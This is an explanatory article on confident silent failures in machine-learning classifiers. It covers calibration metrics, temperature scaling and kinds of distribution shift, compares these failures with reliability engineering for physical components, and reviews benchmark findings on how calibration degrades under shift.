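# Confident silent failure and the loss of calibration under distribution shift

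## What does it mean for a model to fail silently and with high confidence?

A machine-learning classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of answers. For example, it might label a photograph with a species, or a message as "spam" or "not spam". A training procedure adjusts the program's numerical parameters until its answers match the known answers for a large set of examples. The developers then measure accuracy, the share of right answers, on other examples held back from the same collection. This figure holds for data like the training data, but the data may differ once the classifier is in use, because a hospital has bought another scanner or a new species has appeared in front of the camera. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. Data from the same source as the training data are called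 in-distribution, and all other data are called out-of-distribution.

Accuracy often falls when the data shift. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, cite a model that diagnosed pneumonia well from one hospital's chest X-rays but did significantly worse at two other hospital networks. Such a model doesn't crash when its accuracy falls. It still returns an answer for every X-ray in the usual format, usually with an estimated probability that the answer is right.

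A silent failure is a wrong output delivered in the normal form, with no error message, alarm or drop in confidence that the rest of the system could act on. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, use a narrower working definition, an incorrect prediction with a high confidence score. This makes the failures countable, though the count depends on the cutoff for high confidence. *When Shallow Wins* (2026) defines its silent failure rate as the share of all questions with a wrong answer that scores at least 0.65 on a measure of internal consistency.

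The confidence score matters because other parts of the system act on it. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes how deployed vision systems accept confident predictions automatically and hold back uncertain ones. An error with a high score is therefore accepted too. In a clinic, uncertain images would go to a physician, and a confident error would skip that review.

"Silent" also has a looser, operational meaning. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classes an incident as silent if no monitoring alert fired and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. By this definition, 19 of 36 verifiable public incidents with AI systems (53%) were silent. None of the infrastructure failures were silent, which makes sense because a server outage triggers standard error-rate alerts. Public incidents are a selected sample, so 53% is not an estimate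 of the rate for deployed systems in general.

Confident silent failure requires no strategy on the model's part. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from misalignment for this reason, and also from hallucination, in which a language model produces false content. A hallucination that comes with a detectable warning is not silent.

### From raw scores to confidence

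The last step of a classifier's computation yields one raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. For *K* possible answers with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

If a classifier assigns logits of 4, 2 and 1 to "cat", "dog" and "fox", the softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The classifier's answer is "cat", and its confidence is the largest probability, 0.844. The probabilities always add up to one, so even given a photograph of a lamp, the classifier would divide all the probability among cat, dog and fox. With *K* possible answers, confidence cannot fall below 1/*K*.

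There are two common ways to get a comparable confidence score from a language model, and they can give different results. One is to calculate it from the probabilities the model computes for the pieces of text in its answer. The other is to ask the model how sure it is, in per cent.

### Calibration

Nothing in the softmax guarantees that answers with a confidence of 0.844 are right 84.4% of the time. Calibration is the property of confidence agreeing with accuracy. In the standard illustration from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted answer, *Y* the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, perfect calibration means

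$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A reliability diagram shows how well calibrated a model is. It groups the model's predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the model is right less often than its confidence implies.

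Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With *n* predictions in *M* bins, where bin $B_m$ holds $|B_m|$ of them:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here acc is the accuracy in the bin and conf is its mean confidence. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, they measured an ECE of 4.85% for LeNet, a small network designed in the 1990s, and 16.53% for a more accurate 110-layer network. Both figures are for in-distribution test images.

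The absolute value in the formula hides the direction of the error. Overconfidence is the amount by which mean confidence exceeds accuracy; if mean confidence is lower than accuracy, the model is underconfident. A worse weakness of ECE is that useless predictions can score perfectly, as *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out. For example, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces "dry, 70%" every morning has an ECE of zero.

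The Brier score does not reward that forecaster so generously. For each prediction it adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth, with the truth written as 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, and then averages over predictions:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

The prediction in the example above scores 0.04 if the animal is a cat and 1.50 if it is a dog, and lower is better. Scores in this form range from 0 to 2, and spreading probability evenly over four options scores 0.75, as *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) notes. Ovadia and colleagues divide by the number of possible answers, so Brier scores from different papers are not always on the same scale. The score depends on both calibration and how far the individual predictions depart from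 the overall frequencies, so a change in the score alone does not show which of the two changed.

### Temperature scaling

The most common repair for poor calibration is very simple. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one constant *T* before the softmax, so that the new confidence is

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A *T* above 1 flattens the probabilities and a *T* below 1 sharpens them. With *T* = 2, the confidence in "cat" drops from 0.844 to 0.629. "Cat" still has the highest probability, so the model's answer and accuracy stay the same. Engineers leave the network unchanged and choose the *T* that gives the highest likelihood to the known answers on a set of held-out examples.

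For the 110-layer network, fitting this single number cut ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as content moderators, found every general-purpose model overconfident, with best-fitting temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0, where 1 means no correction. But Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out examples and the later test data come from the same distribution, which is false under distribution shift.

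### Kinds of shift

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same. For example, the correct label for a photo of a bus is still "bus" when the photo is taken in fog. Researchers often create covariate shift artificially by blurring or rotating test images by increasing amounts, because they can then keep the original labels.

Subtype shift occurs when a model is given new varieties of a category it has learned. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, illustrate it with a classifier that has learned "vehicle" from aeroplanes and cars and "animal" from birds and cats, and is then shown a ship and a deer. In their sketch, it labels both "vehicle" with equal confidence. Both photographs are sharp, and the correct label for each is among the classifier's options. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call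 to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, classify such cases as covariate shift. Su and colleagues think this is a poor fit because the picture's content has changed, not its appearance.

In concept shift, the correct answer changes while the input stays the same, as when an election changes the answer to "Who is the prime minister?" In label shift, the proportions of the answers change. For example, a clinic has far more influenza patients in January than in July, though the disease looks the same. In new-class shift, some inputs have no correct answer on the list, as when a classifier built to tell apes from bears receives a photograph of a meerkat or, in a more distant example from Jaeger and colleagues, of a house number.

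Using a model can itself cause a shift. If doctors order fewer tests for patients whom a tool rates as low-risk, later patient records will differ from the ones the tool learned from. Saria and Subbaswamy call this policy shift.

In medical imaging, Bungert and colleagues use the terms corruption shift for degraded images, acquisition shift for new sites and scanners, and manifestation shift for unseen variants of a disease. Manifestation shift is subtype shift applied to disease. A move to a new hospital can easily involve several shifts at once.

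### Calibration and ranking

Calibration describes how well confidence matches accuracy over many predictions. Catching individual errors depends instead on wrong answers receiving lower confidence than right ones. Using confidence to separate the two is called failure detection. In practice, a system accepts answers above a chosen confidence cutoff and sends the rest to a person.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the confidence score does no better than chance.

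Calibration and ranking can each exist without the other. The forecaster who says 70% every day is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, because he gives dry and wet days the same number. A model that gives 0.99 to all its right answers and 0.98 to all its wrong ones is badly overconfident if it is wrong half the time, yet a cutoff at 0.985 catches every error. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that a system that only filters by cutoff needs ranking but not calibration, since it can set the cutoff on validation data.

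*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99% but barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUROC of that confidence was 0.529 on trivia questions and 0.519 on mathematical word problems, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

Temperature scaling can correct confidence values, but it mostly preserves the order of the predictions. When the score is a single probability *s* of being right, the rescaled score is the logistic function of $\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, which rises whenever *s* rises, so the order stays exactly the same, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) derives. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports measurements from models that label images pixel by pixel. In one of them, temperature scaling slightly worsened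 ECE, from 0.035 to 0.043, while the AUROC of the uncertainty score stayed at 0.722.

With three or more possible answers, however, raising the temperature can change how inputs rank by confidence. The top probability depends on all the rival answers, so a higher temperature can lower it more for an input with many weak rivals than for one with a single strong rival. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives an example in which two inputs have confidences of 0.576 and 0.512 at *T* = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at *T* = 3. It concludes that such swaps are too rare to improve failure detection much.

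### An invented example with 1,000 predictions

The following made-up numbers show how these quantities change together. A classifier with more than two possible answers makes 1,000 predictions before a shift and 1,000 after, each at one of two confidence levels.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at 0.95 confidence | 900 (855 right) | 850 (595 right) |
| Answers at 0.60 confidence | 100 (60 right) | 150 (60 right) |
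| Accuracy | 91.5% | 65.5% |
| Mean confidence | 91.5% | 89.75% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.2425 |
| Wrong answers at 0.95 confidence | 45 | 255 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.58 |

Before the shift, the model is right on 855 of 900 cases (95%) in one group and 60 of 100 (60%) in the other. Confidence matches accuracy in both groups, so ECE is zero, but the model gives 45 wrong answers with a confidence of 0.95. Bungert and colleagues warn that a perfectly calibrated classifier can still produce many silent failures like these.

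After the shift, answers given with 0.95 confidence are right only 70% of the time, and those given with 0.60 confidence only 40% of the time. The calibration error is 0.85 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.2425. Accuracy has fallen by 26 points but mean confidence by only 1.75 points, so an operator who watched only mean confidence would have little reason to intervene. Su and colleagues call this kind of failure, in which confidence falls far less than accuracy, silent overconfidence.

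Suppose the system accepts every answer with 0.95 confidence and sends every answer with 0.60 confidence to a human reviewer. Before the shift, the reviewer receives 40 of the 85 errors, nearly half. After the shift, the reviewer receives 90 of 345, about a quarter, and the error rate among accepted answers rises from 5% to 30%.

Suppose someone collects the correct answers for the shifted data and uses them to fit a temperature. With "right" and "wrong" as the two outcomes, a *T* of about 3.5 turns 0.95 into 0.70 and 0.60 into 0.53, and ECE drops from 0.24 to about 0.02. Readers could then tell from the scores that 30% of the upper group's answers are wrong. But AUROC would still be 0.58, because the 255 errors in that group would have the same 0.70 score as its 595 right answers.

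## Do physical components give a warning that learned models do not?

The classifier in the invented example gave its operator no way to tell which of its confident answers were wrong. Physical parts often give some warning before they fail. The tread of an aircraft tyre gets visibly thinner, and a worn bearing shakes before it jams. Reliability engineers, who study how and when equipment fails, base many inspection schedules on such signs. But some physical parts also fail without any outward sign, so the difference between machine parts and learned models, though real, is smaller than these two examples suggest.

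### How failure depends on age

Engineers describe how age affects a part by its hazard rate, the chance that a part still working will fail in the next short stretch of use. Nowlan and Heap (1978), in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, calculate it for a jet engine flown by United Airlines. Of the engines leaving the workshop, 69.2% ran for 1,000 hours without failing and 63.9% ran for 1,200 hours, so 5.3% failed between those two ages. An engine that reached 1,000 hours therefore had a 5.3/69.2, or 7.7%, chance of failing in the next 200 hours.

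In the stricter mathematical definition, the interval shrinks towards zero. If *F*(*t*) is the share of parts that have failed by age *t* and *f*(*t*) is the rate at which that share is growing, the hazard rate is

$$h(t) = \frac{f(t)}{1 - F(t)}$$

The best-known plot of hazard against age is the bathtub curve. The hazard starts high because some parts have manufacturing defects or were installed incorrectly. Once those parts have failed, it stays low and roughly flat for a long time, then climbs as the remaining parts wear out.

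The Weibull distribution can describe any one of these stages. Von Hahn and Mechefske (2022), in *Knowledge Informed Machine Learning using a Weibull-based Loss Function*, use it to help predict how long bearings will last:

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-(t/\eta)^{\beta}}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad h(t) = \frac{\beta}{\eta}\left(\frac{t}{\eta}\right)^{\beta - 1}$$

The characteristic life *η* is the age by which 63.2% of the parts have failed. The shape parameter *β* determines whether the hazard falls, stays level or rises with age. When *η* is 100 days and *β* = 0.5, the hazard falls from 1% per day on day 25 to 0.5% per day on day 100, as in the early-failure stage. With *β* = 1, it stays at 1% per day, so an old part is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one. With *β* = 2, it rises from 0.5% per day on day 25 to 2% per day on day 100, as in the wear-out stage.

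Von Hahn and Mechefske use a *β* of 2.0 for ball bearings and 1.5 for roller bearings. Bearings therefore wear out with age, but age is a poor guide to when a particular bearing will fail. With *β* = 2 and *η* = 100 days, a tenth of the bearings fail before day 32 and another tenth are still running on day 152. A workshop that replaced every bearing on day 32 would throw away nine good ones for each one that had already failed. A NASA maintenance guide (2008) shows the same scatter in 30 identical ball bearings run to failure on test machines. Their lives varied so widely that NASA rules out any effective time-based replacement schedule.

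### From vibration to an inspection schedule

The alternative is condition monitoring: measuring the state of each part in service and replacing it when the measurement passes a limit. This relies on the distinction Nowlan and Heap draw between functional and potential failures. A functional failure occurs when an item cannot meet a specified performance standard. A potential failure is an identifiable physical condition showing that a functional failure is imminent. In one of their examples, a bearing inside an electrical generator wears and the generator starts to vibrate. Eventually the bearing seizes, and the generator can no longer turn or produce power.

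Engineers call the moment the vibration becomes detectable P, the moment the bearing seizes F, and the time between them the P–F interval. Suppose the vibration becomes detectable after 4,000 running hours and the bearing seizes at 4,600, a P–F interval of 600 hours. A mechanic who inspects every 600 hours might find nothing at 3,990 hours and come back at 4,590, ten hours before the seizure. If the mechanic inspects every 300 hours instead, the next visit is at 4,290 hours, which leaves 310 hours to order and fit a new bearing.

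In general, the first inspection after P comes at most one inspection interval *I* later. The time left to act is therefore

$$\text{time left} \;\ge\; (\text{P–F interval}) - I$$

When *I* is half the P–F interval, at least half the warning time remains. LUDECA's *How to best determine vibration monitoring intervals for critical machinery*, a vendor's guide, gives this as the typical setting.

Inspecting at intervals of half the warning period may not be enough if the inspection is unreliable. In the example, inspecting every 300 hours guarantees only one inspection with useful time left. If the instrument misses one shaking bearing in ten, the mechanic may have a 10% chance of missing this one. Inspecting every 200 hours guarantees two inspections, with at least 200 hours left after the second. The chance of missing the bearing both times would be only 1%, provided that one miss does not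 make another more likely. Reliabilityweb's *RCM* lists an uncertain inspection method and serious consequences of failure among the reasons to adjust the interval.

The inspection interval depends on how much warning the vibration gives before failure, not on the bearing's 4,000 trouble-free hours. A bearing that ran quietly for 40,000 hours would need the same interval if its vibration still gave 600 hours' warning. Nowlan and Heap allow such inspections only when the warning time is fairly consistent from one bearing to the next. If some bearings gave 600 hours' warning and others 20, inspections every 300 hours would miss most of the second group.

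Airlines also shorten the interval between inspections as damage grows. Nowlan and Heap reproduce inspection instructions for the fixed vanes that guide hot gas into the turbine of a Boeing 747 engine. If the gas has burned a hole no larger than half an inch square, the next inspection is due in 600 hours. The interval falls to 200 hours for a hole of up to three-quarters of an inch, and to 75 hours for a hole of up to one inch.

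### Most aircraft parts did not wear out with age

Airlines once overhauled equipment at fixed ages because they assumed that everything becomes less reliable with age. Nowlan and Heap found from United Airlines' hazard curves for its aircraft components that 89% of the items had no wear-out zone. Their chance of failure was constant or nearly constant for most of their lives. Another 5% became steadily more likely to fail, but had no clear age at which wear-out began. The remaining 6% showed pronounced wear-out, including the 4% that followed the full bathtub curve. At most 11% of the items could therefore have benefited from an age limit. These percentages are shares of item types, not of failures.

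Von Hahn and Mechefske, by contrast, describe the bathtub as the general pattern for common mechanical parts such as bearings. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Nowlan and Heap also found wear-out in simple parts such as tyres, brake pads and compressor blades. A complex item, such as a whole engine, can fail in dozens of ways, each with its own average age, so its combined failures are spread across many ages. Of 50 newly installed engines, 21 failed within 2,000 hours, at an average age of 861 hours, but their failures did not cluster around that age.

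Fixed-age overhaul can therefore be expensive relative to the failures it prevents. Without an age limit, the jet engine described earlier would fail about 552 times in a million operating hours. Overhauling every engine at 2,000 hours would reduce this to about 416 failures, but it would also send about 302 working engines to the workshop. An overhaul can also make a stable item less reliable, because it brings back the early failures that follow assembly.

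Most components in later data from US Navy submarines also showed no relationship between age and reliability, according to Reliabilityweb's *US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*. However, the analysts set a minimum slope for what counted as a relationship. At that slope, a component's yearly failure rate would take 33 years to rise from 10% to 20%, so some components below the cutoff may have been ageing very slowly.

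Wear-out, in Nowlan and Heap's sense, is a hazard that rises with age across a population, and they note that it need not involve any evident change in an individual unit. A warning is a detectable change in one particular unit, so the 89% figure for aircraft items does not measure how many fail without warning. A tyre wears out and also gives warning, but the explosive charge in an ejection seat has a limited shelf life and no observable condition that shows it is about to fail, so crews discard it at a fixed age.

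A part can also give a warning without wearing out. Suppose that bird strikes start cracks in a panel, and that a strike is equally likely at any age. The hazard would be flat, but each crack might grow slowly enough for an inspector to find it. A circuit destroyed instantly by a voltage surge has no rising hazard either, but it gives no warning. The comparison with learned models depends on whether a part gives a warning, which the 89% figure does not measure.

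### Physical failures that are also silent

Some physical components also fail silently. Nowlan and Heap call a function hidden if the operating crew would not notice its loss during normal duties. For example, an aircraft engine's fire detector is active whenever the engine runs. If it breaks, it gives no alarm, just as a working detector gives none when there is no fire.

Airlines deal with hidden functions by testing them. Nowlan and Heap calculate how often, using a device that fails on average once in 2,000 hours. If its hazard is constant and mechanics test it every 500 hours, the chance that it survives from one test to the next is

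$$e^{-500/2000} = 0.78$$

The chance that the device works is 1 just after a successful test and 0.78 just before the next one, so on average it is available about 89% of the time. If 89% is too low, the airline has to test more often. Some fire-warning systems are important enough that crews test them before every flight. These tests work because the tester knows what the device should do when someone triggers it.

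Processors are a more recent example. Programmers usually assume that a broken processor will stop or report an error. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) describes "mercurial" cores at Google. A core is the part of a processor that executes instructions, and a mercurial core has a small manufacturing defect that occasionally corrupts its results, though it otherwise appears to work normally. Google and Facebook (now Meta) each found a few such cores per several thousand machines. Engineers call these unreported errors silent data corruption.

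The defects had escaped the manufacturers' tests. According to the Google paper (quoted in DSHR's Blog, 2021), a small software change can greatly affect a faulty processor's reliability, because the fault may lie in one specific component. Code that never uses that component will run correctly. A mercurial core resembles a classifier under distribution shift because it can work well on one kind of task and fail on another without itself changing.

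VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors* reports that Meta's silent errors left no trace in system logs and that age and temperature could make them worse. Ageing can thus increase the danger of a physical failure without any sign that ordinary monitoring would detect. Meta looks for faulty machines by testing them while they are offline for maintenance and by running smaller tests during normal work. The offline tests cover more of the possible faults.

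### What is left of the contrast

Hardware and learned models can both fail silently, but they differ in where the fault lies. A mercurial core has a physical defect, and its intended behaviour is exactly defined. If it multiplies two numbers wrongly, a healthy core will give a different answer and expose the error. An identical copy of a classifier will not expose an error, because it will return the same wrong label for the same X-ray.

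A deployed model with fixed weights does not wear with use. Its weights, the numerical parameters adjusted during training, are the same after it has labelled a million X-rays. If the hospital then buys a different scanner and the model's accuracy falls, an engineer who compared the stored weights with a backup would find them identical, and the program would run as quickly as before. The accuracy fell because the images changed and the function the model learned fits the new ones less well. Inspecting the model alone would reveal no decaying quantity comparable to the depth of a tyre's tread.

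In reliability engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its function under expected conditions. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* that the training data partly define those conditions. An object absent from the training data is therefore outside the intended operating environment, even when temperature, humidity and vibration are all within their limits.

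A learned model still runs on physical hardware. Shafique, Naseer and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Machine Learning Systems*, list memory errors and variations in chip fabrication among the things that can make a neural network unreliable. A memory error might alter a stored weight, and comparing the weight with a backup could reveal the change. But a model can also become inaccurate when its hardware is working correctly.

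Machine parts can also fail because of a change in their use. In Nowlan and Heap's example, an aircraft engine's high oil consumption may be acceptable on short flights but would exhaust the supply on a long one. The maintenance manual of NAVAIR, the US Naval Air Systems Command, requires engineers to update their analyses when crews start using equipment differently or in new environments. However, a planner can measure the engine's oil consumption and compare it with the length of the flight. NAVAIR's manual defines a pump's function as supplying 3,000 pounds per square inch, give or take 200, and a gauge shows whether it does. An X-ray classifier's label must match the patient's disease, but no gauge on the classifier measures whether it does.

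A model can show wear-out in the statistical sense, which is a hazard rate that rises with age. If hospital images drift further from the training data every month, the model's errors become more frequent as the time since training increases. Unlike replacing a worn tyre, installing a fresh copy of the model would not help, because the copy has the same weights and makes the same mistakes.

A classifier's confidence is its closest equivalent to a vibration reading. Vibration is a useful warning because the wear that causes it also leads a mechanical part to seize. Confidence comes from the same calculation as the answer, with no separate measurement of whether the answer is right, so experiments are needed to show whether it falls along with accuracy.

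A gradual decline in accuracy can still show up once the true labels arrive. Suppose a clinic's classifier starts at 92% accuracy and loses one point a month as new scanners replace old ones. The clinic wants a warning at 90% and cannot accept less than 85%, so its P–F interval is the five months between those two points. But biopsies confirm each diagnosis only after three months, and the clinic reviews the results once a month, so it may learn of the fall to 90% four months late, with one month left to act. If the clinic replaced all its scanners in one weekend, accuracy could drop below 85% at once. Unless some other signal revealed the failure sooner, the clinic would not learn of it until biopsy results arrived three months later.

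## How much does calibration worsen when inputs shift?

In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues compared uncertainty methods on a large scale to test whether confidence falls along with accuracy when data shifts. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the shift grew, whichever method they used. Some later image models, however, have a lower calibration error on shifted photographs than on ordinary ones, even though their accuracy drops.

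### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues compared seven ways of getting a confidence score. The simplest used the top probability of a plain network, and the second used the same network after temperature scaling on unshifted data. A deep ensemble averaged the probabilities of ten networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Dropout averaged many predictions from one network, with different random parts switched off each time. Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learned a range of plausible values for each weight and averaged predictions over samples from those ranges. The last two methods applied dropout or SVI to only the network's final layer, which takes much less computation.

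The main image tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet, a much larger collection in 1,000 categories. To create shifts of known strength, the researchers applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each, producing 80 altered versions of each test set. Another test used 37 million records from the advertising company Criteo to predict whether someone will click on an advertisement. Each record has 26 coded features, and the researchers replaced their codes with random ones at increasing rates. Real codes also appear and disappear over time, though less randomly.

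The table gives quartiles of ECE over the shifted versions of each dataset, for four of the seven methods. The middle half of the versions had an ECE between the lower and upper quartiles.

| Data | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| | Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
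| | Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Plain network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| | Dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| | Deep ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Ad clicks | Plain network | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| | Dropout | 0.043 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| | Deep ensemble | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

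The spread within each row, which an average would hide, matters as much as the differences between rows. For the plain network on CIFAR-10, confidence and accuracy differed by less than six percentage points on a quarter of the altered test sets, and by almost 29 points or more on another quarter. Someone who knows only that the inputs have shifted can't tell whether the gap is small or large.

Temperature scaling reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on both image collections, but it helped least where the error was largest. On CIFAR-10 it cut the lower quartile and the median by about 61% and the upper quartile by 38%. On ImageNet the cuts were 46%, 29% and 21%. Temperature scaling made the ad-click model's ECE worse at all three quartiles. The model's Brier score also got worse, so the result doesn't depend on how ECE is calculated. Temperature scaling had almost eliminated the calibration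 error of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network, but they had tested it on unshifted photographs.

Deep ensembles did best overall on images. On ImageNet, the upper quartile of their calibration error, 0.053, was lower than the plain network's lower quartile. Ten networks have more capacity than one, which could have explained the result, so Ovadia and colleagues also trained single networks with twice as many filters. These were no better calibrated under medium and strong shifts, so averaging separately trained networks seems to help in a way that extra size does not. Five networks gave most of the benefit, although each one adds a full network's computation.

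Ensembles did not always have the advantage. On the ad-click data, their ECE was slightly higher than the plain network's at every quartile, although their Brier score was better. Dropout had the lowest median and upper-quartile ECE on that data. On handwritten digits that were rotated or moved sideways, SVI coped best with strong shifts, despite having the lowest accuracy on unaltered digits. But SVI was hard to get working on larger problems, and it failed badly on the ad-click data, with an ECE of 0.254.

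Two further tests included inputs whose correct label was not among the model's options, so they measured confidence on those inputs, not ECE. In the first, a text classifier was trained on ten of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup messages and then received messages from the other ten. Temperature scaling barely increased its uncertainty on the new topics. Only the ensemble was consistently less certain about the new topics than about those it was trained on.

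In the second, a classifier learned to assign DNA sequences to ten classes of bacteria and then received a mixture of those classes and 60 unfamiliar ones. Its accuracy on the familiar classes was about 80%. On the mixture, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 0.9 or higher. That figure depends partly on how much of the mixture was unfamiliar, because the classifier could only answer with one of the ten classes it had learned and so was always wrong about the others. But if a laboratory had accepted every answer at that confidence from this mixture, more than 35% of the answers it accepted would still have been wrong.

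### Newer image models

The image networks in the 2019 benchmark were ResNets, which process a picture by sliding small filters across it, an operation called convolution. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 image models from 16 families. These included the Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixer, which also doesn't use convolutions.

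Calibration error generally rose with the severity of corruption in the ImageNet photographs. It rose more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other model families, both before and after temperature scaling. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary photographs but better calibrated under strong corruption.

Minderer and colleagues also found that the model families with the best calibration on ordinary photographs tended to have the best calibration on shifted ones. Ovadia and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that better calibration on ordinary test data does not usually mean better calibration after a shift, but they compared methods applied to the same kind of network rather than different networks. Calibration on unshifted data can therefore help an engineer choose between networks, but it is a poor guide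 to which method will work best after a shift.

For the best model families, calibration decayed so slowly that Minderer and colleagues thought the loss of accuracy would matter more in practice. They support this with a calculation for a system that can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. They compared two models, one with a classification error 0.08 lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty as long as the system declined no more than 70% of cases. Because the difference in ECE was so small, the calculation does not show that accuracy would still matter more if the calibration error were 0.288, the upper quartile for the plain CIFAR-10 network.

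*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found a larger break with the 2019 pattern. It compared three older image models (ResNet, ViT and Swin Transformer) with three newer ones from 2022 and 2023 (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). ViT, one of the more robust models in the 2021 study, counts as older here.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer models were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT. The researchers then tested all six models on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. Ninety-five of these were made by applying 19 kinds of corruption at five severities each. The other two, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, contained new photographs. ImageNet-V2 was collected later by the original procedure, and ImageNet-A is a set of especially difficult pictures.

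As the corruptions became more severe, the older models' calibration error rose, as in earlier studies. The newer models' calibration error fell, although they too became less accurate. On ImageNet-V2, expected calibration error rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older models and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. On ImageNet-A, the older models' calibration became much worse, while the newer models' hardly changed. ImageNet-A consists of photographs picked because a ResNet misclassified them, which puts the ResNet at a disadvantage. ImageNet-V2 has no such bias, so it is the fairer comparison.

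### How calibration error can fall while accuracy falls

The explanation lies in the direction of the error. Let *g* be mean confidence minus accuracy, so that a negative *g* means underconfidence. If the model errs in the same direction at every confidence level, ECE is simply the size of *g* with its sign removed. Suppose *g* has the value $g_0$ on ordinary data and a shift adds an amount *d*. Then

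$$\text{ECE before} = |g_0|, \qquad \text{ECE after} = |g_0 + d|$$

Hekler and colleagues found that *d* was generally positive for both old and new models. Confidence usually fell under shift, but accuracy fell further. If a model starts out calibrated or overconfident, any positive *d* increases its ECE. If it starts out underconfident, a positive *d* offsets the underconfidence, and ECE falls as long as *d* is less than twice the initial gap. A larger *d* leaves the model more overconfident than it was underconfident at the start, so ECE rises.

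The following invented figures, all in percentage points, show both cases. The recalibrated rows use a temperature fitted on the ordinary data.

| | Ordinary data | Moderate shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Older model:** accuracy | 80 | 68 | 40 |
| Confidence | 84 | 78 | 62 |
| Gap | +4 | +10 | +22 |
| Gap after recalibration | 0 | +5 | +15 |
| **Newer model:** accuracy | 86 | 76 | 50 |
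| Confidence | 77 | 71 | 52 |
| Gap | −9 | −5 | +2 |
| Gap after recalibration | 0 | +5 | +14 |

Shift raises confidence relative to accuracy in both models. The older model's gap between the two grows from 4 points to 22. The newer model starts out underconfident by 9 points, so the same effect shrinks its gap to 2. Under the severe shift, the newer model is wrong half the time but has an ECE of only about 0.02. Its mean confidence also drops from 77% to 52%, so an operator would have some sign that the inputs had changed.

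The table also shows how recalibration can backfire. To correct underconfidence on ordinary data, engineers fit a temperature below 1, which raises confidence. This removes underconfidence that would have offset the rise in the gap under shift. In the invented example, recalibration raises the newer model's gap under severe shift from +2 to +14. The older model needs a temperature above 1, which lowers confidence. This still helps under shift because the model remains overconfident.

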